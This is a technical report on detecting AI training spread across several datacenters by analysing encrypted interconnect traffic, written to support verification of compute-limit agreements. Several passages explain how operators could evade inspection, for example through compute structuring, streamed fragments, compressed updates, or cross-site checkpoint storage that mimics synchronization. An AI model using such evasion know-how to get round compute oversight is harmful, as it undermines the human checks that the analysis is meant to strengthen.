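# Telling AI training traffic from other traffic on encrypted links between datacenters

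## What crosses a link between datacenters and what an inspector can see

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together. These chips exchange data almost constantly, so until recently all the chips for one model were in a single datacenter. The largest companies have now trained single models across several datacenters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. They expect more such runs because the biggest draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to find in one place. Pooled training means training one model on chips at two or more sites that exchange updates over a link. The links are datacenter interconnects, the high-capacity fiber lines between datacenters.

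Pooled training can undermine any agreement that limits AI by capping the computing power of each site. Suppose the cap is 10,000 chips per datacenter. An operator with five datacenters, each at the cap, could connect them and train one model on 50,000 chips, and an inspector who counted the chips at every site would find no violation. Kryś and colleagues describe a similar tactic called "compute structuring", in which someone splits a training run into smaller workloads, each below a regulatory threshold, and runs them in parallel at different cloud providers. Cutting the fibers between datacenters would prevent pooled training, but the same fibers carry customers' requests, backups and database traffic. A rule that allows these other uses depends on telling their traffic from training traffic, and operators commonly encrypt what they send.

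That leaves the inspector with metadata, which is whatever can be seen without decrypting: volume, timing, packet sizes and, on some links, addresses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that an operator's declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared pooled training between known datacenters falls under the second. They focus on activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months, so the inspector would have time to look for them. One of the six verification layers they propose would use network taps, devices that copy or measure the traffic on a cable, to compare the data passing between chips with what the operator has declared. This would require much more access than collecting metadata does.

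### Four kinds of traffic

Synchronization is the exchange of gradients or weights that keeps copies of a model the same during training. For example, two clusters in different states might each train a copy on different documents and periodically synchronize the copies.

Inference is the use of a trained model. For example, if the datacenter nearest a customer is full, the operator might forward the customer's question to another site, which sends the answer back a few characters at a time.

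Storage access means reading and writing data held at another site, as when a cluster saves a checkpoint (a snapshot of a partly trained model) to disks there. Replication copies stored data or model weights to another site for safety or faster access, for instance when an operator places a finished model closer to its users. Such a copy can be large. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up 1,620 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, according to *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols.

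These categories describe the purpose of a transfer, which an inspector cannot observe directly on the link. A copy of a model's weights sent from one site to another is replication if the second site uses it to serve customers, and part of synchronization if the second site continues training it, but the bytes could be identical in both cases. A checkpoint that one cluster writes to a remote disk and another cluster then reads looks like storage access at both ends, though the two clusters may be training together. Any difference between synchronization and the other categories must therefore be in the pattern of many transfers.

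### A training step and the all-reduce

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In one training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and compute the gradient. The gradient is a second list, with one number for each parameter indicating in which direction and how strongly to change it. The chips then change every parameter a little and start on the next batch.

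Data parallelism speeds this up by giving several copies of the model different shares of the batch. Each of N copies arrives at its own gradient, g₁ to g_N. If the copies are to stay the same, all of them must apply the same change, so they apply the average:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the change. Real training adds refinements that do not affect the traffic in ways that matter here. All-reduce sums the gradients over all participants and returns the result to each of them. Fressancourt and colleagues describe a version in which one participant collects and adds everything. In a common alternative, each of the N participants collects one Nth of the gradient from all the others, adds it up, and sends them the result. If the gradient takes G bytes, a participant sends (N − 1)/N × G bytes in each half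 of this procedure, or 2(N − 1)/N × G in total.

For two sites, the formula gives G in each direction if the chips within each site first add up their gradients and send only the total over the link. The amount sent depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of chips at each site. With a model of 100 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient entry, each site sends and receives 200 gigabytes at every synchronization, which would occupy a link of one terabit per second for 1.6 seconds.

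Developers also split the model itself, and most of the traffic from those splits cannot travel far. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and must exchange results within tens of microseconds, according to Fressancourt and colleagues. A round trip through fiber takes about ten microseconds per kilometer of distance, so these chips can be at most a few kilometers apart. Pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers, can work with delays of tens of milliseconds, and data parallelism can work with delays of hundreds of milliseconds. For the first iteration of a small GPT-type model on 32 GPU nodes, Fressancourt and colleagues cite an estimate of 85 gigabytes of tensor-parallel traffic, one gigabyte of pipeline-parallel traffic and 741 megabytes of data-parallel traffic. An inspector at the edge of the site would therefore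 miss most of the communication in a training run and would have to work with the traffic that can withstand longer delays.

Training traffic has a recognisable pattern, at least in the simplest case. Fressancourt and colleagues describe it as "on-off": a few large flows start and stop at about the same time, and very little data moves while the chips compute. The rate at which this cycle repeats is the cadence of the training run. Sites that synchronize at every step produce a burst at every step, but bursts are much rarer in low-communication training because sites work separately for many steps.

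### What each layer of encryption leaves visible

Data crosses a network in nested envelopes. An application's message goes into segments that carry port numbers, the segments go into packets that carry IP addresses, and the packets go into Ethernet frames that carry the hardware (MAC) addresses of neighbouring devices. On long fibers, the frames go into an optical transport signal. An operator can encrypt at any of these levels. Encryption hides what is inside the envelope at that level but leaves the outside readable, because the equipment along the way needs it for delivery. Extracting information from what stays readable is called traffic analysis. Hopps (2023) notes in *IP Traffic Flow Security* that traffic patterns may reveal information even when the data are encrypted.

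**TLS**, the protocol behind secure web pages, encrypts data between two programs. The addresses and ports of both machines remain visible, as do the start and end of each connection. An observer can use these to compile flow records, which are log entries that give the source, destination, start time, size and duration of one transfer. The current standard, the IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, states that observers can analyse the length and timing of encrypted packets, and it includes no specific defense against this. Applications can pad their messages, which adds delay and traffic.

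**IPsec** usually runs between two gateways, one at each site. The sending gateway encrypts each whole packet, including its original addresses, and puts it into a new packet addressed to the other gateway. An inspector therefore sees only traffic between the two gateways, even if thousands of machines are communicating through them. Packet sizes and timing remain visible because conventional IPsec puts only one inner packet into each outer packet, according to the IETF's *IP Traffic Flow Security* (2021), a draft of the standard that Hopps later completed. The standard is designed to break this link between inner and outer packets, but operators have to choose to use it.

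**MACsec** protects Ethernet frames between two neighbouring devices, or between two devices connected by a provider's Ethernet service. Nokia, which makes routers, documents that MACsec encrypts everything after its own header and leaves both MAC addresses in clear text. This hides IP addresses and ports. According to Seaman's *MAC Privacy protection* (2020), an adversary can still use the MAC addresses, the sizes of frames, the times at which devices send them, and the amount of data. The addresses add little on an interconnect, because every frame may carry those of the same two routers at its ends. The IEEE's 2023 amendment to the MACsec standard, also titled *MAC Privacy protection*, lets operators hide the original addresses and frame sizes and control when frames are sent.

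**Optical-layer encryption** hides far more, because transport equipment transmits at a set rate whether or not it has data to send. The ITU-T's *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025) describes how this equipment packs customers' signals into fixed-length frames and sends them back to back, with filler wherever there is no data. Several signals can share one frame. Without encryption, an observer could unpack the frames and tell data from filler. FlexOsec, one scheme for encrypting them, covers the entire payload area, according to the ITU-T's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024). Filler and data should then look alike, so an observer could not tell a full link from an idle one. The frame's alignment and overhead fields stay readable, and the overhead that ITU-T describes includes identifiers for the two ends of the connection and an indicator of how the capacity is divided.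 An observer may therefore learn how much traffic the link could carry, but not how much it does carry.

An Ethernet fiber also carries an idle signal whenever there are no frames to send, but MACsec does not encrypt that signal, so an observer can still measure the gaps between frames.

| Encryption | Endpoints | Packet sizes | Flow boundaries | Timing | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Both machines, with ports | Visible, unless padded | Visible | Visible | Visible |
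| IPsec between gateways | The two gateways | Visible, plus a small overhead | Merged into one stream | Visible | Visible |
| MACsec | The two neighbouring devices | Visible | Merged into one stream | Visible | Visible |
| Optical layer (FlexOsec) | The two ends of the optical connection | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Only the capacity |

Merging flows in an IPsec tunnel does not always hide them. An observer can see when a single large transfer begins and ends if the tunnel is otherwise quiet, but on a busy tunnel the observer sees only the total traffic and has to guess at the individual flows.

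Operators can use several of these layers of encryption at once, and an outside observer sees only what the outermost layer leaves visible. Optical encryption is well suited to links between datacenters. Nokia's *A protocol for Optical Data Unit service encryption* (2015) notes that data on these links travel over public networks and need encryption, and presents encrypting at the optical layer as an alternative to using a packet gateway that may save effort and cost. Not every operator encrypts at the optical layer. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, nacicankaya expects that providers often remove TLS from customers' traffic before it reaches the datacenter, so traffic crossing the site boundary may already be plain text. An inspector cannot rely on this, because an operator could add encryption at any time for legitimate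 reasons.

### Where the inspector stands

A transfer looks different depending on where it is observed. It passes from a server to a switch, then to a router at the edge of the site, then to optical equipment, and finally onto the fiber. If the operator encrypts at the optical layer, an inspector with a tap on the fiber records a constant stream. A tap between the router and the optical equipment records frames with their sizes and times. The operator's switches can log individual flows with the internal addresses of the machines, and the operator knows which addresses belong to AI chips, disks or web servers.

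Turner (2013) wrote in *Security over SONET/SDH*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, that encrypting a link protects users from traffic analysis by everyone except their own network provider. The encryption therefore also protects against analysis by an inspector until the operator gives them access.

Tapping the fibers is the easy part. A passive tap is a splitter that diverts some of the light from a fiber. According to nacicankaya, existing hardware can read headers and add timestamps at 800 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange runs dozens of comparable devices. Only a few fibers leave a typical site, but the inspector has to tap all of them because a single untapped fiber is enough to synchronize training.

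An inspector with access further inside could read the switch logs, but these come from the party under inspection, which could delete or alter entries. Comparing the logs with a tap outside might reveal this, as long as the tap gives a true total. A tap on an optically encrypted link does not, so the comparison shows only that the logged traffic would have fitted on the link. The inspector would then want their own tap on the inner side of the encryptor, but that tap would also record a good deal about the operator's customers. Seaman notes that organisations can be obliged to keep that sort of information private. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and IP addresses might expose a training run divided among different cloud providers, but that this will be hard unless the providers share information.

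### The detection problem

From any of these positions the inspector faces a statistical test. Let x(t) be what the inspector records in time interval t, in the simplest case the number of bytes in each direction, and let b(t) be the permitted traffic and s(t) the synchronization traffic of a pooled training run. The inspector has to decide between two hypotheses:

- x(t) = b(t): the link carries permitted traffic only.
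- x(t) = b(t) + s(t): the link carries permitted traffic and pooled training.

This is harder than sorting clean recordings of training from clean recordings of inference, because the link carries permitted traffic whether or not training is happening. A method that separates the two in a laboratory may fail when a training burst is mixed with a backup and many customers' requests.

The test can miss a link that carries pooled training (a missed detection) or flag one that does not (a false alarm). The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted traffic samples that a detector wrongly flags as training. At a rate of 0.1 percent, an inspector who runs hourly tests on 1,000 links that carry only permitted traffic will get about 24 false alarms a day. Requiring several alarms in a row before acting helps if the errors are independent, but often they will not be, because a nightly backup that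 resembles training tonight will resemble it again tomorrow.

An inspector can detect a small increase in traffic by measuring for long enough, but only if the average volume of permitted traffic is known. Suppose training raises the average volume by μ per interval, and permitted traffic fluctuates around its average with standard deviation σ. After n independent intervals, the total excess is √n × μ/σ standard deviations. If μ is a tenth of σ, the excess reaches three standard deviations after 900 hourly readings, a little over five weeks, and a large training run can last longer than that. If the inspector does not know how much permitted traffic to expect, growth in that traffic could explain the excess equally well, and more readings will not distinguish the two. The operator's past traffic is a poor baseline because it may already include training.

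For this reason, total volume is likely to matter less than patterns such as a regular cadence, nearly equal amounts in both directions, and the same few endpoints month after month. But the operator schedules both the training and much of the other traffic, so it can partly control both s(t) and b(t). Testers can measure a false-alarm rate on ordinary links, but the rate of missed detections they find holds only for the kinds of training run included in the test.

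## Calculated traffic of training spread over several sites

The synchronization traffic s(t) of a pooled training run follows from a few design choices, mainly how often the sites synchronize, how many bits they send per parameter, and whether they send the whole model at once. An inspector can therefore calculate what to look for before tapping a link.

### The load on a link between two sites

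Two sites that add up their own gradients before using the link send about one copy of the gradient in each direction per synchronization. If each site holds 100 copies of the model, adding first cuts the traffic on the link by a factor of 100. The average rate in each direction is then:

rate = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ seconds between synchronizations

Synchronizing a model with one trillion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, moves 2 terabytes (TB) each way. If training steps take 10 seconds and the sites synchronize at every step, that is 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) each way. On a link of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), each exchange would take 40 seconds, and chips that had to wait for it would be idle 80 percent of the time. The operator would have to buy more capacity or synchronize less.

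Going from two sites to any larger number less than doubles the traffic each site sends. In an all-reduce, each site sends one copy of the gradient when there are two sites and 1.75 copies when there are eight. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated a model with 5 billion parameters and one-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, the sites needed 113 Gb/s with two datacenters and 198 Gb/s with eight. The simulated figure for two is higher than the 80 Gb/s the formula gives, presumably because chips must compute a gradient before they can start sending it, which leaves only part of each step for the transfer.

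Ordinary internet connections are too slow for this kind of training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one synchronization of a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days at 60 megabits per second (Mb/s), a typical home upload speed.

### DiLoCo: synchronizing every few hundred steps

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), from 2023, lets the sites work separately for H steps at a time. All M sites start from the same weights, θ_old. Each trains on its own share of the data with an ordinary optimizer and arrives at its own weights, θ_1 to θ_M. It then calculates how far it has moved:

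Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

The sites average these differences with an all-reduce and treat the average as a gradient. A second, "outer" optimizer uses it to update θ_old, and all sites start the next round from the result. The outer optimizer has momentum, so each update also moves partly in the direction of earlier ones.

Each difference contains one number per parameter, like a gradient, so each synchronization is as large as before but happens H times less often. With H = 500, the trillion-parameter model sends 2 TB each way every 5,000 seconds, an average of 3.2 Gb/s. On the 400 Gb/s link this is a 40-second burst every 83 minutes, and the link carries no training traffic more than 99 percent of the time. Sending 4 bits per parameter shortens the burst to 10 seconds and lowers the average to 0.8 Gb/s, or 0.2 percent of the link's capacity.

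Plain DiLoCo produces rare, intense bursts of traffic. The peak rate does not fall, because the sites wait for each exchange to finish and the operator wants to keep that wait short. Spreading the 2 TB over 500 seconds would lower the rate to 32 Gb/s but leave the chips idle 9 percent of the time.

It is less clear how far an operator can lengthen the interval between synchronizations. Epoch AI notes that the inventors of DiLoCo went up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance, but two later papers report larger losses. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested eight copies of a model on slow connections. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.7 at an interval of 100 steps to 22.7 at 500 and 28.2 at 1,000. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a run over three supercomputers that synchronized every 1,000 steps. Communication added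 only 6 percent, but the model reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for one trained at a single site. Both papers used slow or awkward infrastructure, and the supercomputer run tested only one small model. Still, 500 steps looks closer to the upper end of what works than to the middle, so an operator who cares about quality may synchronize more often and send more data.

### Sending the model in fragments

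In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues removed most of the burst. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronized the fragments in turn. They kept the chips training while a fragment was in transit and reduced each transmitted number to 4 bits.

Suppose the operator divides the trillion-parameter model into 20 fragments and synchronizes each one every 500 steps, so that a fragment leaves every 250 seconds. At 4 bits per parameter, a fragment contains 25 gigabytes (GB), which would take half a second to send at full speed, but it no longer has to arrive immediately. In Douillard and colleagues' tests on a model with 500 million parameters, the loss worsened by less than 0.2 percent when updates arrived up to 10 steps late. They recommend a delay of at most 5 steps, which is 50 seconds here. The fragment could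 then cross at 4 Gb/s, or 1 percent of the link's capacity. The average rate is still 0.8 Gb/s, but slower, more frequent transfers replace the 10-second burst at full capacity.

Developers have good reasons to synchronize less often even if nobody is watching the link. In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, the streaming method needed only 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep chips busy 95 percent of the time. Synchronizing at every step needed 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s, respectively. With the streaming method, larger models did not need faster links, because their steps took longer and left more time for each transfer. In an actual training run of a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the sites synchronized every 100 steps and exchanged 1.1 TB in total. Conventional training would have exchanged 441 TB for almost the same loss.

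Streamed traffic still has a regular cadence, because the schedule is fixed before training starts and the same sequence of fragments recurs every H steps. But in a footnote, Douillard and colleagues mention an extreme version that would send a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters, leaving no bursts or fragments to recognise. They give no results for it, and in their other tests, dropping numbers at random did much more harm than rounding them.

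Decoupled DiLoCo also removes the need for sites to train in lockstep. Each site sends fragments to a central program, the syncer, which combines whatever has arrived and returns the updated fragment. The syncer can proceed with a contribution from a single site, but it normally allows a short grace period for others. The timing of transfers therefore depends partly on chip speed, failures and congestion. If a site drops out for long, it has to copy the weights and the optimizer's internal state from another site before it can rejoin. Douillard, Rush and colleagues put the size of this copy at three times that of the model. For the trillion-parameter example, that is 6 TB in one direction at 2 bytes per number, which an inspector could easily mistake for replication.

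They used 24 fragments and sent one at every step, so each fragment crossed the link once every 24 steps. With the trillion-parameter model, this would average 67 Gb/s at 2 bytes per parameter, or 17 Gb/s at 4 bits. The flow is much steadier than in plain DiLoCo but about 20 times larger than with an interval of 500 steps. Going below 4 bits did not work in their tests, where the loss rose by 0.09 percent at 4 bits and by 32 percent at 2 bits.

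How the operator divides the model also affects the traffic pattern. Dividing it by layers can leave some steps without any transfer, which makes the traffic bursty. Douillard, Rush and colleagues instead packed individual arrays of weights into fragments of similar size, with no clear effect on quality. The embedding, a table that turns tokens into numbers, still formed a much larger fragment than the rest, so a larger transfer should recur every 24 steps. This would probably not help identify the training of very large models. An embedding for 262,000 tokens in a model 16,384 numbers wide has 4.3 billion parameters, while an average fragment of the trillion-parameter model has 42 billion.

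### Sparse updates through cloud storage

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed the updates much further. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with up to 20 participants at a time, most of them using eight or more Nvidia B200 chips. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It stored what it left out and added most of it to the next update. This "error feedback" may be why 2-bit values worked here but failed in Google's tests.

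Compression reduces the update to about 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than at 32 bits. An update of the trillion-parameter model would shrink to 27 GB. If the sites synchronized every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B, traffic would average 0.7 Gb/s. This is about the same as for 4-bit DiLoCo with synchronization every 500 steps, so an operator can save bandwidth by compressing updates more, synchronizing less often, or both.

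Covenant-72B trained in a very regular cycle. Every participant computed for a fixed 20 minutes, and synchronization then took 70 seconds on average. By step 110,000, late in the run, this cycle had repeated more than 3,600 times. The link rates are less certain. Lidin and colleagues state limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, but an update of this model should be about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 Mb/s, longer than the average synchronization.

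Sparse updates are hard to sum in transit because each participant keeps different entries. In this run, each participant uploaded its update to cloud storage and downloaded the others' updates. With 20 participants, each downloads 19 times as much as it uploads. With two sites, the volumes would be equal again, but a flow record would show each site exchanging data with a storage provider and might show no connection between the sites.

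### Pipelines across sites

In the methods so far, every site holds the whole model. In pipeline training, each site holds some of the layers. The first site runs text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the second. The second site runs the remaining layers, measures the error, and sends back the gradients of those activations. The gradients of the weights can stay inside each site. For every token, a list of numbers as long as the model is wide crosses the link in each direction:

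rate = tokens per step × width × bytes per number ÷ seconds per step

This formula does not include the number of parameters. Suppose the trillion-parameter model represents each token with 16,384 numbers, as Meta's Llama 3 405B does, and handles 16 million tokens per step. Each step then sends 0.52 TB each way, or 420 Gb/s. That is about a quarter of the traffic from synchronizing gradients at every step, but 130 times the traffic from DiLoCo synchronizing every 500 steps.

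The operator divides each batch into microbatches to keep both sites busy. With 16 microbatches, 33 GB would cross in each direction 16 times per step, so the traffic has a short cycle within the longer cycle of the steps. Only activations cross at the start of a step and only gradients at the end, so the two directions carry equal traffic over a whole step but not at every moment. In the simplest schedules, data crosses the link twice per microbatch, while in others it crosses four or six times.

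In *CrossPipe*, Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025) simulated training Llama 3 405B across two sites. On a 32 Gb/s link, a pipeline was about three times as fast as synchronizing gradients at every step. At 512 Gb/s, the pipeline took 1.3 times as long as training in a single datacenter. Delays of up to 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each stage of such a large model computes for about 109 milliseconds. Fressancourt and colleagues give a lower tolerance for pipelines in general, in the tens of milliseconds. Chen and colleagues also find pipelines more attractive for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Synchronizing such a model requires sending the gradients of all its parts, but the activations sent through a pipeline do not grow with the number of parts.

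Pipelines need fast links unless the operator compresses the activations. Chen and colleagues measured only 1.4 to 5 Gb/s between cloud regions. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes pipeline training over dedicated optical equipment that carries 3.2 Tb/s across 120 kilometers, which would be ample for the 420 Gb/s in the example above. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis Research has shrunk activations up to 100-fold and trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. The same compression would reduce the 420 Gb/s to about 4 Gb/s, if it works for a model more than 100 times larger.

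### How far low-communication training has scaled

Google's results show no consistent loss of quality at the sizes tested. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and Decoupled DiLoCo came close to conventional training on standard tests. At 9 billion parameters, it averaged 68.0 percent on text tasks and 55.3 percent on tasks with images, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 percent for conventional training. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with groups of chips in several parts of the United States, and training ran about as fast as with all the chips in one datacenter. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of this work, gives the link rate as 2 to 5 Gb/s. Conventional training over the same links was more than 20 times slower, although the researchers call that comparison somewhat contrived because they had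 reserved no extra bandwidth.

Covenant-72B is a larger model, but the evidence of its quality is weaker. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data. It did worse than Llama on several tests of common sense. The models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison shows only that the method can produce a broadly competitive model of that size. The training run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations and was the largest published run of the DiLoCo type as of May 2026, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

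Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the largest models of the time. The computing power of such runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is gathering enough chips, and that bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit soon. An operator that already owns several large datacenters does not have the problem of gathering chips.

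To estimate what larger runs could do, Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator. He considers a developer who wants to avoid a rule that requires registration of clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The developer spreads the training over many clusters just below the limit and connects them at 100 Mb/s with a delay of 100 milliseconds. The simulator multiplies the total computation by an efficiency η:

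η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from synchronizing only every H steps. It equals 1 − α log₁₀(H), and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters, so an interval of 50 steps costs about 9 percent.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing updates. Rahman sets it to 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging copies that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is the largest loss in most of the runs.
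- η_act is the loss from compressing activations and applies only to pipelines.

A separate factor lowers the result if the model is too small for the amount of training, which happens when small clusters lack the memory for a larger model. Under these assumptions, 34 clusters costing $31 million in total could match single-site training of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion.

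The 10²⁵ run costs $13 million at 1 Gb/s, $31 million at 100 Mb/s and $119 million at 30 Mb/s, so the cost doesn't rise in proportion to the drop in bandwidth. Over the same three bandwidths, the cheapest interval between synchronizations rises from 2 steps to 19 and then 61, so bursts are rarer on slower links. At 10 Mb/s the cost jumps to $2.8 billion and the best method is a pipeline.

These figures depend on long extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but some of his scenarios exceed those limits by factors of up to 300 in size and 250 in number of copies. Two large datacenters are an easier case because they have plenty of memory and need only two copies that synchronize over the link. Divergence between the copies should therefore reduce efficiency only slightly. In the simulator, a run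 with two clusters keeps 80 percent of its efficiency, while one with 34 keeps 37 percent.

For the trillion-parameter model, the best-tested intervals are therefore about 24 to 100 steps, and 500 is possible but riskier. At 4 bits per parameter, the traffic is 17 Gb/s with an interval of 24 steps, 4 Gb/s with 100, and 0.8 Gb/s with 500. No published run has tested any of these settings on a model of that size.

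### Signs that survive each method

An inspector could look for four signs of synchronization in its simplest form: equal volumes in both directions, transfers of the same size, regular intervals between transfers, and a duration of weeks or months. The table shows the first three for the trillion-parameter model.

| Method | Average each way | Equal volumes | Repeated transfer size | Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
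| Synchronizing every step, 2 bytes | 1.6 Tb/s | Yes | 2 TB | 10 seconds |
| DiLoCo, 500 steps, 2 bytes | 3.2 Gb/s | Yes | 2 TB | 83 minutes |
| DiLoCo, 500 steps, 4 bits | 0.8 Gb/s | Yes | 500 GB | 83 minutes |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 20 fragments, 4 bits | 0.8 Gb/s | Yes | About 25 GB | About 4 minutes |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 24 fragments, 4 bits | 17 Gb/s | Mostly, except when a site rejoins | About 21 GB | About 10 seconds, with variations |
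| Sparse updates, 30 steps | 0.7 Gb/s | Only with two sites | 27 GB | 5 minutes |
| Pipeline, 16 microbatches | 420 Gb/s | Yes, over a whole step | 33 GB | Under a second, within 10-second steps |

Traffic volume is most reliably equal in both directions when there are only two sites, since each needs the other's update and the updates are equally large. With more sites, the balance depends on how the updates are routed. A central relay, such as the one in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), would leave no direct traffic between the training sites.

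If an inspector can separate one transfer from the next, the size of each gives some indication of the model's size. Transfers of two terabytes at regular intervals would suggest a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, but could equally mean four trillion at 4 bits each. Transfers are easy to separate in plain DiLoCo because there are long gaps between them, but hard to separate in Decoupled DiLoCo because two fragments are being sent at any time.

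Cadence is a less reliable sign of training. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* found that the time gradients took to travel between Amazon's cloud and several universities varied substantially with congestion and routing. A link that the operator owns should be steadier. Several sites training together can also average in pairs that change from round to round, as in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, so any one link carries traffic only in some rounds.

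Long duration remains a sign of training under every method, because none of them shortens the months of computing that a large model takes. It is also the least specific sign, since backups and customer services run for years. Duration therefore helps mainly by giving the inspector time to find one of the other signs. All of these calculations are for pretraining, the longest phase of making most models. Reinforcement learning, which often follows, mixes training with inference and has a different traffic pattern.

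## Traffic of inference, storage, replication and reinforcement learning

The four signs of synchronization help an inspector only if permitted traffic rarely shows them. Operators publish little about this traffic, so calculation is again the best starting point.

### Inference

Text takes up little space. If a site with 100,000 GPUs produces 10⁸ tokens per second at 4 bytes per token, its whole output is 3.2 Gb/s. Training the trillion-parameter model with DiLoCo, with 500 steps between synchronizations and 2 bytes per parameter, also averages 3.2 Gb/s, so an observer could not tell the two apart by average volume alone.

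The assumed speed is realistic. Using figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own servers, nacicankaya estimates that 256 GPUs generate 385,000 tokens per second, or about 1,500 each. The format of the text affects traffic volume much more than the speed does. Providers that stream an answer to a customer commonly wrap every token in a message with a model name, a time and other labels, which takes about 250 bytes per token and raises the 3.2 Gb/s to 200 Gb/s. An operator that forwards answers between its own sites can leave out the wrapping, so the same service can produce very different volumes on different links.

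The wrapping also affects the balance between the two directions. At DeepSeek's published speeds, the same 256 GPUs would read about 442,000 tokens per second, slightly more than they write. Text alone would therefore flow in nearly equal amounts both ways, like synchronization between two sites, but the wrapping would make answers take up about 50 times as much space as prompts. The balance also depends on how customers use the model, since a program that reads long documents and writes short summaries sends far more than it receives.

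Inference traffic differs from synchronization traffic mainly in its fine structure. It consists of a huge number of short messages of varying sizes, and its volume should rise and fall with customers' daily activity. Like training traffic, it continues for months. Most of it doesn't need to cross an interconnect, because a site can send answers directly to customers.

Images and video need more capacity. If each of the 100,000 GPUs finished a one-megabyte image every five seconds, the site would send 160 Gb/s. If every eight GPUs together produced one 5 Mb/s video stream in real time, the site would send 63 Gb/s. Both generation speeds are assumptions, and real ones vary widely between models. Nearly all of this traffic flows outward, because a prompt for an image is usually a few lines of text.

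Attention caches are the bulkiest product of inference. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each word of the answer. Some operators, including DeepSeek, use one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers, so the first group must send its caches to the second. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, a cache takes up about 0.5 megabytes (MB) per token at 2 bytes per number, so a 10,000-token prompt creates a cache of about 5 GB. If a site processed 10⁸ prompt tokens per second and sent the caches for 1 percent of them to another site, the traffic would be about 4 Tb/s, more than synchronizing the trillion-parameter model at every step would produce.

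Operators have a good reason to avoid sending caches that far. The 10,000 tokens of text take up only 40 kilobytes, and the other site can rebuild the cache from them with some computing. Some designs compress the cache so that there is less to send. DeepSeek's V3 model needs about 70 kilobytes per token, which would reduce the 4 Tb/s to about 0.6 Tb/s. Cache traffic flows from the chips that read the prompt to the chips that write the response, and the size of each transfer depends on the length of the prompt. It therefore lacks synchronization's equal volumes in both directions and repeated transfer size, though its total volume could easily hide a training run.

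### Weights, checkpoints and datasets

When an operator releases a new model, it copies the weights to every site that will serve it. For the trillion-parameter model, each 2 TB copy looks exactly like one half of a plain DiLoCo exchange. But no transfer of similar size comes back, and the next copy may not follow for weeks.

Checkpoints are harder to tell apart from synchronization. A developer that trains at a single site may save copies of the run at another site as a backup. If the copy includes the optimizer's internal state, each checkpoint is 6 TB, the same size as the copy a site needs to rejoin Decoupled DiLoCo. Sent once an hour, checkpoints average 13 Gb/s and occupy the link for two minutes at a time. Like synchronization, they are all the same size, arrive at regular intervals and continue for as long as the training does. Only their direction distinguishes them from synchronization,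 because almost all the data flows from the training site to the storage site.

Even that difference can disappear if two sites each train a separate model of the same size and store their checkpoints at each other's site. A cap on each site's chips would allow this. The link would then carry 13 Gb/s in both directions, in equal hourly transfers, for months. This would look very much like plain DiLoCo between two sites, although neither site uses the other's checkpoints in training. The operator would have an ordinary reason to store checkpoints this way, since each site already has the disks and the link.

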